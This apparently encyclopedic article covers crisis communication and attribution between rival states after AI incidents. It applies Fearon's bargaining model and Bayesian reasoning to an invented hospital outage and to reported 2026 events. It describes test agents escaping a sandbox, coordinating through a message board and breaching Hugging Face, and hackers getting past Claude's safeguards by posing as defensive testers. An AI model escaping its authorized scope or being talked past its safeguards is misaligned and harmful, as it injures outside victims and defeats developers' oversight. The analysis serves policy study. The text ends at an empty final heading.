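# Crisis communication and de-escalation after a rival's AI incident

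## How a rival's AI incident can become a crisis

Crisis communication, in international relations, is the exchange of messages between rivals who each see a raised chance of open conflict. De-escalation means reducing a conflict's intensity or scope. Governments built most of the tools for both, such as hotlines and advance warnings of strikes, with missiles, warships and aircraft in mind. Advanced artificial intelligence has added a new kind of event for rivals to misjudge. When an AI system in one country does damage in another, the injured government has hours or days to decide whether the cause was an accident, negligence or an attack, and how to respond. A message from the other government may help it decide well, or may change nothing, because the injured government has no reason to believe it or because a lack of information was not the problem. When calm follows, it can be hard to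 tell whether the message caused it or whether both governments wanted restraint from the start.

### Incident, crisis, escalation

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, acts outside its authorized scope, or is used as a means of attack. A program that escapes its test network and copies a stranger's files counts, even if it damages nothing. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, proposes a narrower definition. It requires actual harm, such as injury to people or disruption of critical infrastructure, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". The wider definition fits relations between rivals better, because a government that discovers a foreign system inside its networks is unlikely to wait for damage before it reacts.

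A crisis is a short period in which rivals see a raised chance of open conflict and must decide under time pressure, as in July 1914, the month before the First World War. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a database of such episodes, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) identify crises by three perceptions among a state's top decision-makers: a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Because these are perceptions, an AI incident that kills nobody can start a crisis and a worse one can fail to, depending on what leaders believe it was.

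*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Germany raised the intensity of the First World War when it introduced poison gas. Iraq tried to widen the scope of the 1991 Gulf War when it fired missiles at Israel, which had stayed out. Whether an act crosses a threshold depends more on how the participants see it than on how much damage it does. By the study's account, the first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more harm than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima that August, yet both American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

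Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defense target in western Bosnia simply because they suited the task, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. The RAND study distinguishes this from accidental escalation, in which operators bomb the wrong target or stray across a border. An AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own) that breaks out of a test is closer to accidental escalation. The risk of inadvertent escalation comes from the response, for example if the injured government disables the servers the agent runs on without knowing that the rival's armed forces also use them.

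### Three routes from incident to conflict

The most obvious way an incident can become a crisis is for one side to misread the other's intent. In late 1950, as United Nations forces drove into North Korea, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to communicate its intention to enter the war, but did so too subtly and did not realize that Washington had missed the point. *Dangerous Thresholds* counts the result, two more years of fighting, among the most significant cases of inadvertent escalation. An AI incident could be misread in a similar way if one side's botched test looks to the other like the start of an attack.

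A government may also recognize that the incident was an accident and still fear losing an advantage if it waits. If a rival's system has breached its defenses by mistake, the rival could use the same system to breach them deliberately next month. Officials who believe this may prefer to act before that happens.

Ministers whose hospitals or power stations have failed must also show voters at home, or a ruling party, that they have responded. If they publicly blame the rival on the first day, they will find it politically hard to accept an innocent explanation two days later.

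None of this makes war likely. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, grants that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but finds few wars that broke out without policymakers' authorization. That is a reason to doubt stories in which a glitch starts a world war. But misreading a rival can still lead to a war that policymakers authorize. Chinese leaders authorized the intervention in Korea, and U.S. leaders had misjudged what would provoke it.

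### Why rivals fight when both would lose

War harms both sides, so leaders ought to prefer a settlement that gives each side roughly what it would have won by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from finding one.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting would be *a* for A and *b* for B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, and any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than war. If *p* = 0.6 and each side's losses are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both should prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders of unified states might still fail to agree on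 such a settlement.

One cause of war is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reason to exaggerate or conceal them to get better terms. Fearon adds a step in which B may announce what it would fight over before A makes its demand. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is unchanged.[^1] If some form of words led A to ask for less, every B would use it, whether resolute or bluffing, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

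A state's signal is informative when a bluffing state would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making promises that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. These signals are dangerous because what makes them believable also makes them hard to take back. Powell (2006) describes the choice a state faces under uncertainty as a trade-off between risk and return. The more it offers, the more likely the other state is to accept, but the less it keeps for itself.

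The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides know everything relevant and still cannot settle, because one of them would have an incentive to break the deal and nobody can enforce it. A large advantage in striking first creates this problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1, as before. A now needs a share of at least 0.65 to keep the peace, but B will concede no more than 0.55. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but at least one of them would break any such deal. A shift in power over time can also create a commitment problem. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

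*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to a race for superhuman AI and finds the commitment problem more serious. The argument is strong if AI offers a sudden and lasting advantage. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often remove every workable deal, and notes that leaders did not reason that way even in 1914. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of deals, which makes other causes of war worse.

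### What a message can cure

Information can dispel some fears. If neither side wants to attack and each would do so only because it expects the other to, they have a coordination problem, which Fearon thinks communication would easily resolve. Inadvertent escalation is similar. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that an adversary in this position needs an explanation before anyone tries to frighten it. But someone must first notice that there is something to explain, and in 1950 neither capital did.

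A bare message is much less useful when the problem is private information. After an AI incident, the responsible government would say "it was an accident" whether or not it was, so the claim alone should not persuade a careful listener. Evidence that a guilty government would not provide, such as system logs, access for investigators or a visible shutdown, might be persuasive. But that evidence can be too valuable to give. Fearon describes Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904. Japanese leaders knew their army was better than the Russians supposed, but simply saying so would have persuaded nobody, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A government faces much the same problem if its best proof of innocence is a record of how its most advanced AI system works.

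A commitment problem comes from what the parties will be able to do later, so no message can solve it by changing what they know now. Something in the situation has to change. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have reason to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack.

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor and so leaves out domestic pressure, though he calls internal politics very important in practice. A private explanation can give ministers a reason for restraint, but nothing to show the public. A public apology would give them something to show, but would do some political damage to the government that makes it.

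### How an AI incident differs from a missile or ship accident

When an AI system misbehaves, the private company that runs it will usually be the first to know, and the news then has a long way to go to reach national leaders. A navy, by contrast, knows where its own ships are, and a collision is over in minutes and leaves damage that both sides can see. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects the technical teams who work directly with a model to learn of a danger first, even in a government-run project. She also shows that getting news to leaders quickly takes a dedicated system. The United States set up CRITIC in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials, and in its first year it cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A warning from a company's engineers would have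 further to go, because it would first have to pass through managers and lawyers.

An AI agent may also still be acting while diplomats discuss the incident, whereas a missile has stopped moving by then. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for probing security, could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) cites an FBI estimate that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Few governments could assemble the right officials in that time, let alone agree on a message to send abroad.

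It is not clear that governments would know whom to assemble. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. In their pilot study, governments looked less ready for loss of control over an AI system than for AI-enabled biological or cyber threats, and less able to act on private AI infrastructure than elsewhere. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed were rated as having no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the response. The researchers stress that these ratings are limited. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and none was rated more than twice.

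### An invented case: nine hours without hospital systems

Suppose a company in state A is testing a new AI agent on a replica of a computer network. A faulty setting lets the agent reach the open internet, where it breaks into the network of a firm in state B that runs records and scheduling systems for hospitals. It disables both systems for nine hours. Hospitals postpone operations and divert ambulances, but doctors confirm no deaths. A and B are rivals with a history of spying on each other's networks. Nobody in A's government ordered the intrusion or knew of the test. This case is fictional, but it resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

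The clock starts when the hospital screens go blank. The table assumes that A sends B no message.

| Hour | The company | Government of A | Government of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers see odd outbound traffic. They do not connect it with a hospital. | Knows nothing. | Hospitals report the failure. Officials suspect a software fault. |
| 6 | Engineers know the agent got out and have stopped the copies they can find. Others may still be running. Managers and lawyers debate whom to tell. | Knows nothing. | The cyber agency has traced hostile commands to rented servers in A. It does not know who controls them. The outage continues. |
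| 24 | Logs show how the agent escaped, and no human order to attack. The company has told A's government. | Officials have the company's account but no independent check. They know their own services ordered nothing. | Systems have been back since hour 9. Ministers know the harm and that the intrusion came from A. They do not know that an AI agent acted without orders. |
| 72 | Engineers have reconstructed nearly the whole route, from logs that also expose how the agent works. | Ministers are confident that it was an accident. | Investigators recognize the work of an AI agent. They cannot tell a failed test from a weapons trial or a disguised state operation. The press wants retaliation. |

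At hour 6, a company has the facts B most needs. With a warning then, B's engineers could learn which connections to block and test the advice at once, without trusting anyone's motives. By hour 72, A's government has the facts, but it would be asking B to believe a claim about intent, which Fearon's argument gives B reason to discount.

### The instruments

Any response to an incident depends on attribution, the judgment of who caused it and on whose orders. Developers can supply part of the evidence by reporting to one another and to their own governments. The simplest tool between states is notification, in which one state tells another about its own incident or planned action. A hotline is a standing direct line between governments for urgent messages. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel specifically for AI incidents. Armed forces use military channels,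 which are lines or regular meetings, to prevent or manage dangerous encounters. Leaders who want to talk without admitting it can use a back channel, a private route around official diplomacy.

Other instruments concern what the injured side will do. A red line is a stated limit backed by the threat of a serious response. In a pre-notified response, B would retaliate but warn A beforehand, directly or through a third party. A proportionate response is one that B limits in relation to the injury it suffered. Under international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make the responsible state stop and repair its breach. Before an incident, rivals can also agree on confidence-building measures, which are practices that lower the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's weapons or capabilities.

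[^1]: The result holds for equilibria in which A does not choose at random among demands. Fearon notes that reputation can change the result if the two sides expect to meet often enough in similar disputes.

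## Telling an accident from an attack

By hour 72 of the invented hospital case, investigators in state B know that an AI agent caused the outage but not why. At least four explanations fit the evidence they have. The agent may have malfunctioned, doing something its developer neither intended nor could reasonably have prevented. The developer may have been negligent, for example if nobody checked the network settings before the test. A third party, such as a criminal gang, may have stolen or rented the agent and aimed it at the hospitals' supplier. Or A's government may have ordered the intrusion. In each case, the investigators would see the same hostile commands coming from rented servers in A, and most of the evidence that would distinguish these explanations is in A.

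| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who probably holds it | What B would want from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Logs of a test that began normally, with safeguards in place that failed | The company | Technical help, and a fix before testing resumes |
| Negligence | The same logs, plus warnings that staff ignored or checks they skipped | The company, which has a reason to hide it | Compensation and stricter supervision |
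| Misuse by a third party | Stolen passwords, payments, messages between the culprits | The company, banks, police in several countries | Arrests |
| State operation | Orders, contracts, a choice of targets that suits A's interests | A's government, and perhaps B's spies | An end to the operation, and B may retaliate |

If B mistakes a malfunction for negligence, it may demand too much money. If it mistakes negligence for a state operation, it may retaliate against a government that ordered nothing.

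Contractors make it harder to distinguish private misuse from a state operation. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking group whose web domains the U.S. Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group had operated since 2018 for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. If a contractor like that went beyond its instructions, the foreign government could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, even as the victim correctly accused it of paying the intruders.

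### Which system, and on whose orders

Technical attribution means identifying the system that carried out an intrusion, including the servers, the hacking tool and the AI model that ran it. Political attribution means judging who gave the orders. Whether a state is legally responsible is a separate question with its own rules.

The AI system used in an attack and the people directing it can come from different countries. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, recounts that Anthropic's model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic said the people directing it were a Chinese state-sponsored group, who got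 past the model's safeguards by presenting the job as defensive testing. A victim who had identified only the AI system would have traced the attack to an American company.

Sometimes investigators cannot settle even the technical question. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, the Israeli security firm Dream found that the attackers had built their tool from two open-source frameworks, but could not determine which model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a source.

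A company that runs a model on its own servers can check which account gave the instructions. Nobody keeps such records when attackers download an open model and run it themselves. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. Account records can also mislead investigators. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found attackers using ARTEX, the AI tool for probing security, to steal the keys that customers use to access AI models, then using the stolen keys to pay for more thefts. An investigator who traced the account in such a case would first reach a customer whose keys had been stolen.

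### How far a notice should reassure B

When network traces do not show who gave the orders, B's ministers may learn something from how A behaves. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much. The numbers here are invented. For simplicity, "accident" covers both malfunction and negligence, "attack" means a state operation, and criminals are left out.

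Suppose B's ministers start with a 20% chance that the outage was an attack. They think A would promptly send a notice, with logs that B's engineers can check, after 60% of accidents but only 15% of attacks, because after an attack A would have to forge logs good enough to pass. Out of 100 such outages, 80 would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. B would receive a notice after 48 of the accidents and 3 of the attacks, so a notice lowers the chance of an attack to 3 in 51, or about 6%. B would receive no notice after the other 32 accidents and 17 attacks, so the lack of a notice raises the chance to 17 in 49, or about 35%.

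The same calculation is quicker with odds. B multiplies the odds of attack before the notice by the ratio of the chance of a notice after an attack to the chance after an accident, here 15 to 60. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16. If an attacker could imitate the notice equally well, the ratio would be 60 to 60 and the chance of attack would stay at 20%, whether or not a notice arrived. If an attacker could produce a good forgery 40% of the time, B would put the chance of attack after a notice at about 14%.

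A message should change B's estimate only to the extent that a guilty government would find it hard to fake. This is a quantitative version of Fearon's argument about bluffing. Logs that match the traffic B's own engineers recorded should change the estimate a good deal, because a forger would have to guess what those engineers had seen.

Ministers who distrust A more to begin with will be harder to reassure. If they start at 60%, the same notice lowers their suspicion only to about 27%, which is still higher than the first group's was before the notice.

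Silence from A is also weaker evidence of an attack in the first hours than it is days later. At hour 6 of the hospital case, A's government does not know that anything has happened. If the chance of a notice by then is 5% after an accident and 1% after an attack, silence raises the chance of an attack only from 20% to 21%. By hour 72, an innocent government would probably have heard from the company, so its silence would look more suspicious. To interpret silence, B has to know how quickly A's government hears from companies. If A required companies to report within a day, silence on day three would be stronger evidence of an attack.

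Whether a notice changes what B does depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Let *u* be B's loss if it leaves an attack unanswered and *w* its loss if it retaliates for an accident. If those are its only two choices, B should retaliate when the chance of attack is above *w*/(*u* + *w*). If *u* is three times *w*, the threshold is 25%, so B holds back after a notice and retaliates after silence. If *w* is three times *u*, the threshold is 75% and B holds back either way. In this example, a notice can prevent retaliation only if B's threshold lies between 6% and 35%, the chances of attack after a notice and after silence. With a lower threshold, B would retaliate even after a convincing notice, and with a higher one it would hold back even without a notice.

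### The ARTEX affair

The spread of the AI tool ARTEX in the second half of 2026 made it hard for governments and security companies to tell who was behind attacks that used it. A Chinese engineer who went by "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The Chinese security company ThreatBook later said ARTEX had begun as an employee's personal project, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. The engineer said the tool was meant for authorized testing and denied any part in the attacks. He or she withdrew it in October, but other people had copies by then.

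Both spies and ordinary thieves used ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists a South Korean gang and a Chinese espionage group among its users. Police arrested seven suspected members of the gang over attacks on more than 90 organizations. The espionage group used the tool against more than 200 organizations in 14 countries, according to the American security firm CrowdStrike. So the use of ARTEX does little to identify an intruder. The choice of AI model is not much better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI found attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, but the FBI attributed this preference to capability, low cost and weak safeguards, which would appeal to a thief of any nationality.

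CrowdStrike nevertheless relied partly on the tool when it investigated thefts of customer data from South Korean banks. It judged with "moderate confidence" that the culprit was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, because the tool was made in China and the prompts were in Chinese (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). The prompts are better evidence than the tool's origin, but an attacker who expected investigators to read them could easily have written them in another language.

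Microsoft made a firmer attribution on October 21, six days after the first public reports of a break-in at ConnectWise, which provides software to IT firms. It assessed that a "China-state aligned" group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX in the attack. Microsoft was well placed to investigate because the intruders were trying to enter its customers' cloud accounts and it had followed the group since 2021. ConnectWise agreed that a China state-aligned group appeared to be responsible. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that ConnectWise based this partly on intelligence from Microsoft, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Calling the group "aligned" is also a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the attack.

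Reports even differed on the size of the attack. Microsoft said the group had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments and that most of its targeting had failed. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the FBI's alert, wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to that many. According to iAfrica, the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised. A minister who mistook 2,250 for a count of breaches would overstate the number of confirmed breaches almost fourteenfold.

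The FBI issued its alert on November 13 and blamed "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Four days later, it said that both criminals and state-aligned hackers were using the tool, according to News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). On November 30, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend U.S. civilian networks, confirmed that it had responded to incidents involving this type of tool at federal agencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies affected. ARTEX was one of five tools it listed.

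The claim that Chinese hackers used ARTEX against the U.S. government comes from unnamed officials. On December 4, *The New York Times* reported their view that China-linked hackers were "most likely responsible" for breaches at several agencies, including the FBI and the CIA. According to the Hindustan Times, it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier years. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that the officials tied ARTEX specifically to suspected intrusions into an FBI crime database and Agriculture Department systems. Another official told the Associated Press that a breach of a CIA system had exposed no classified information. In its November 13 alert, the FBI had not linked ARTEX to the agency breaches or blamed China for them, and Microsoft's findings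 about Storm-0940 do not show that the same group was involved.

China's embassy in Washington denied the accusation, said that China opposes hacking, and called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Beijing routinely denies such charges, and an embassy would issue the same denial whether or not it was true. In the terms of the hospital example, the denial should not change the estimate.

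President Trump did not dispute that China was spying. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he told Fox News, adding that he thought the Americans were better at it. He treated the breaches as espionage, which both governments practice and expect. That kept tensions down even though his officials suspected a rival state. The affair is poor evidence of how he would respond if a foreign AI agent had shut down American hospitals and left them without patient records for nine hours. Espionage is a familiar category for stolen information, but there is no similar category for an outage like that.

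### What players asked for in a simulated crisis

Exercises can put people in the position of B's ministers, although nothing real depends on their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Across the runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former U.S. officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

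In the first of the game's two turns, attacks on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States kill 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Players aren't told who or what is responsible, and in every run they tried to work it out because the best response depended on the answer. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

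Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive responses. Some looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In the hospital case, State B could likewise block traffic from the rented servers, which would protect the hospitals without accusing anyone.

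In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading worldwide, with unknown motives. The players said they had lacked a reliable way to find an agent's origin or owner and a way to judge whether an attack was accidental or intentional. They also wanted a private line to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both governments would be familiar with the threat before they had to act on it. Some suggested that AI companies would have to help with the analysis because they have much of the expertise.

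The exercise is good evidence that attribution would dominate the discussion in Washington. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could attribute the incident, because the organizers supplied the answer between turns. All the players were on the American side, so nobody playing China could doubt an American explanation or refuse to cooperate. Players who had agreed to join an exercise about advanced AI may also have thought of a rogue agent sooner than ministers would on an ordinary day.

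In later exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). A foreign victim would trace the attack to a government-backed system and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the government was behind it. The Viral Uplift scenario in the RAND report *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) combined the accidental release of an AI-generated virus with the activities of several state and non-state actors. Officials facing this scenario might have to deal with an accident and a deliberate attack in the same week.

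### Do accidents cause wars at all?

A skeptic could say that mistaken attribution is a rare danger because leaders frequently hold back even after a deadly provocation. Lin-Greenberg (2024) makes this case for restraint in *Wars are not accidents*. It responds to a long-standing worry among political scientists, described in the CNAS version of the argument, that a technical failure, a false alarm or an unauthorized act by an officer could start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, U.S. policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between Washington and Tehran. A large Iranian missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not lead to full-scale war either.

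Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, are more dismissive. They accept that reducing the risk of accidents is reasonable, but argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for war rather than its cause.

Leaders can discount an accident only if they recognize it as one, and an AI incident may not look like an accident. Ship collisions and stray missiles often leave signs of error. An escaped AI agent, however, is still pursuing a goal, so it may search for weak points and try a second route when the first fails. Investigators are used to seeing that pattern from human intruders, and the better the agent is at its task, the more its malfunction will resemble a planned operation.

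This reply explains well how B could get the facts wrong, but it is weaker as a prediction of war. In 1962 American officials did not know whether Moscow had ordered the attack on the plane, and they still waited. Leaders who fear a war can hold back before they know who gave the order. However, the plane was a single loss. An agent that is still breaking into hospitals gives ministers a reason to act before the investigation ends, and the RAND players also leaned toward acting early when they feared further attacks.

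Lin-Greenberg argues that restraint also depends on rivals communicating, directly or through others, so that they do not misread each other and both can claim some success. If both governments want to avoid a war, checkable logs could shorten the dangerous period considerably. But a government already looking for a pretext could call the hospital outage an attack regardless of what was in the logs.

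## What AI developers tell one another and their governments

After an AI incident, system logs can calm a government only if someone, usually a company employee, finds them and hands them over. Before diplomats have anything to send, the company's staff must detect what their system has done, judge it serious, and report it to people outside. If they fail at any of these steps, a hotline is of little use, because the officials at both ends know equally little. On July 12, 2026, when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, no channel would have helped the U.S. government explain the intrusion, because OpenAI itself did not yet know about it.

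Poor detection also makes the notices that do arrive less convincing. In the earlier calculation, a notice lowered state B's estimate of an attack from 20% to about 6%. Suppose B knows that A's companies often miss their own accidents, so that only 30% of accidents produce a prompt notice instead of 60%. Notices still follow 15% of attacks, since a government that ordered an attack does not need a company to tell it. Out of 100 outages, B now receives 24 notices after accidents and 3 after attacks, so a notice lowers B's estimate only to 3 in 27, or 11%. The other 56 accidents go unexplained, up from 32. The one benefit is that silence is weaker evidence of an attack, raising B's estimate to 23% instead of 35%.

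### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the breach but did not take them seriously enough. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network on June 27. Staff on call traced it to AI agents taking a test of hacking skill and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had compromised an internal server. They took it offline, made repairs, reported a software flaw to the software's maker the next day and resumed the tests on July 7. Engineers have a routine for reporting software flaws, but they had none for strange behavior by agents. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand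 what was happening.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and on July 16 it announced in a blog post that an AI agent had hacked it. The agent had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the hacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

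The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI on July 20. After another alert the day before, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and published the news on July 21.

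OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the proof, and they needed only a few identifiers to connect the parts. None of those identifiers revealed how OpenAI's models work. So developers can sometimes clear up an incident without sharing the evidence they most want to protect. Sharing was unusually easy in this case, though, because OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and neither company had to worry about helping a foreign intelligence service. Rival governments would be slower to tell each other which passwords an intruder had stolen.

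Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people gave Reuters a different account of the timing. They said OpenAI realized its agent was responsible after Hugging Face's post of July 16. If they are right, OpenAI may have known for up to four days before it told the victim. OpenAI's version is more detailed, and Hugging Face could contradict it if it were false, but OpenAI has an interest in the later date. Even on OpenAI's dates, nine days passed between the first intrusion and the first warning, while in the invented hospital case ministers in B were facing calls for retaliation after three days.

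It is harder to establish what the U.S. government learned, and when. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an unnamed person who said OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. A White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. But when Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked whether OpenAI had shared information with any agency, the company named none in its reply, he complained in a September 2 letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026). A foreign government trying to check OpenAI's account in July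 would have struggled to find out which American office had the facts.

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. He thought Americans would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. Until July 20, Hugging Face could not have distinguished a deliberate attack from what had actually happened.

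### An account that kept growing

OpenAI took five weeks to give a full account. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. In early August its staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through a message board. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations it had asked to investigate, published a 91-page analysis the same day. The two reports showed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

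A rival government that had accepted the July account might have felt deceived in August, even if OpenAI had shared everything it knew at each stage. The risk is smaller if the first notice states which facts may change. It also helps if the victim confirms part of the account. Hugging Face's report supported OpenAI's claim that its agents were trying to solve a test and meant no harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A suspicious reader has more reason to believe this from Hugging Face, which was hacked, than from OpenAI.

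METR and Redwood also made part of OpenAI's account more credible. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its investigation had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether OpenAI was negligent. A foreign government deciding whether to demand compensation would need to know both.

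Hugging Face got help from GLM 5.2, a model made by the Chinese startup Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face said the model succeeded where several leading models that run on their developers' servers had struggled, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Defenders may struggle partly because safeguards against hacking can also block people investigating a hack. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee raised this problem with OpenAI in a July 31 letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

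Hugging Face probably turned to GLM 5.2 before OpenAI's disclosure, although International Business Times reports that it did so afterward. OpenAI's July post describes Hugging Face as already working with open models when the two companies connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that a Chinese model helped Hugging Face end the attack two days after detecting it. Whatever the order, Hugging Face did not need Beijing's cooperation to use the model. The episode is evidence that a rival's technology can help contain an incident, but it is little evidence of whether the rival's government would help.

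### When the victim is abroad

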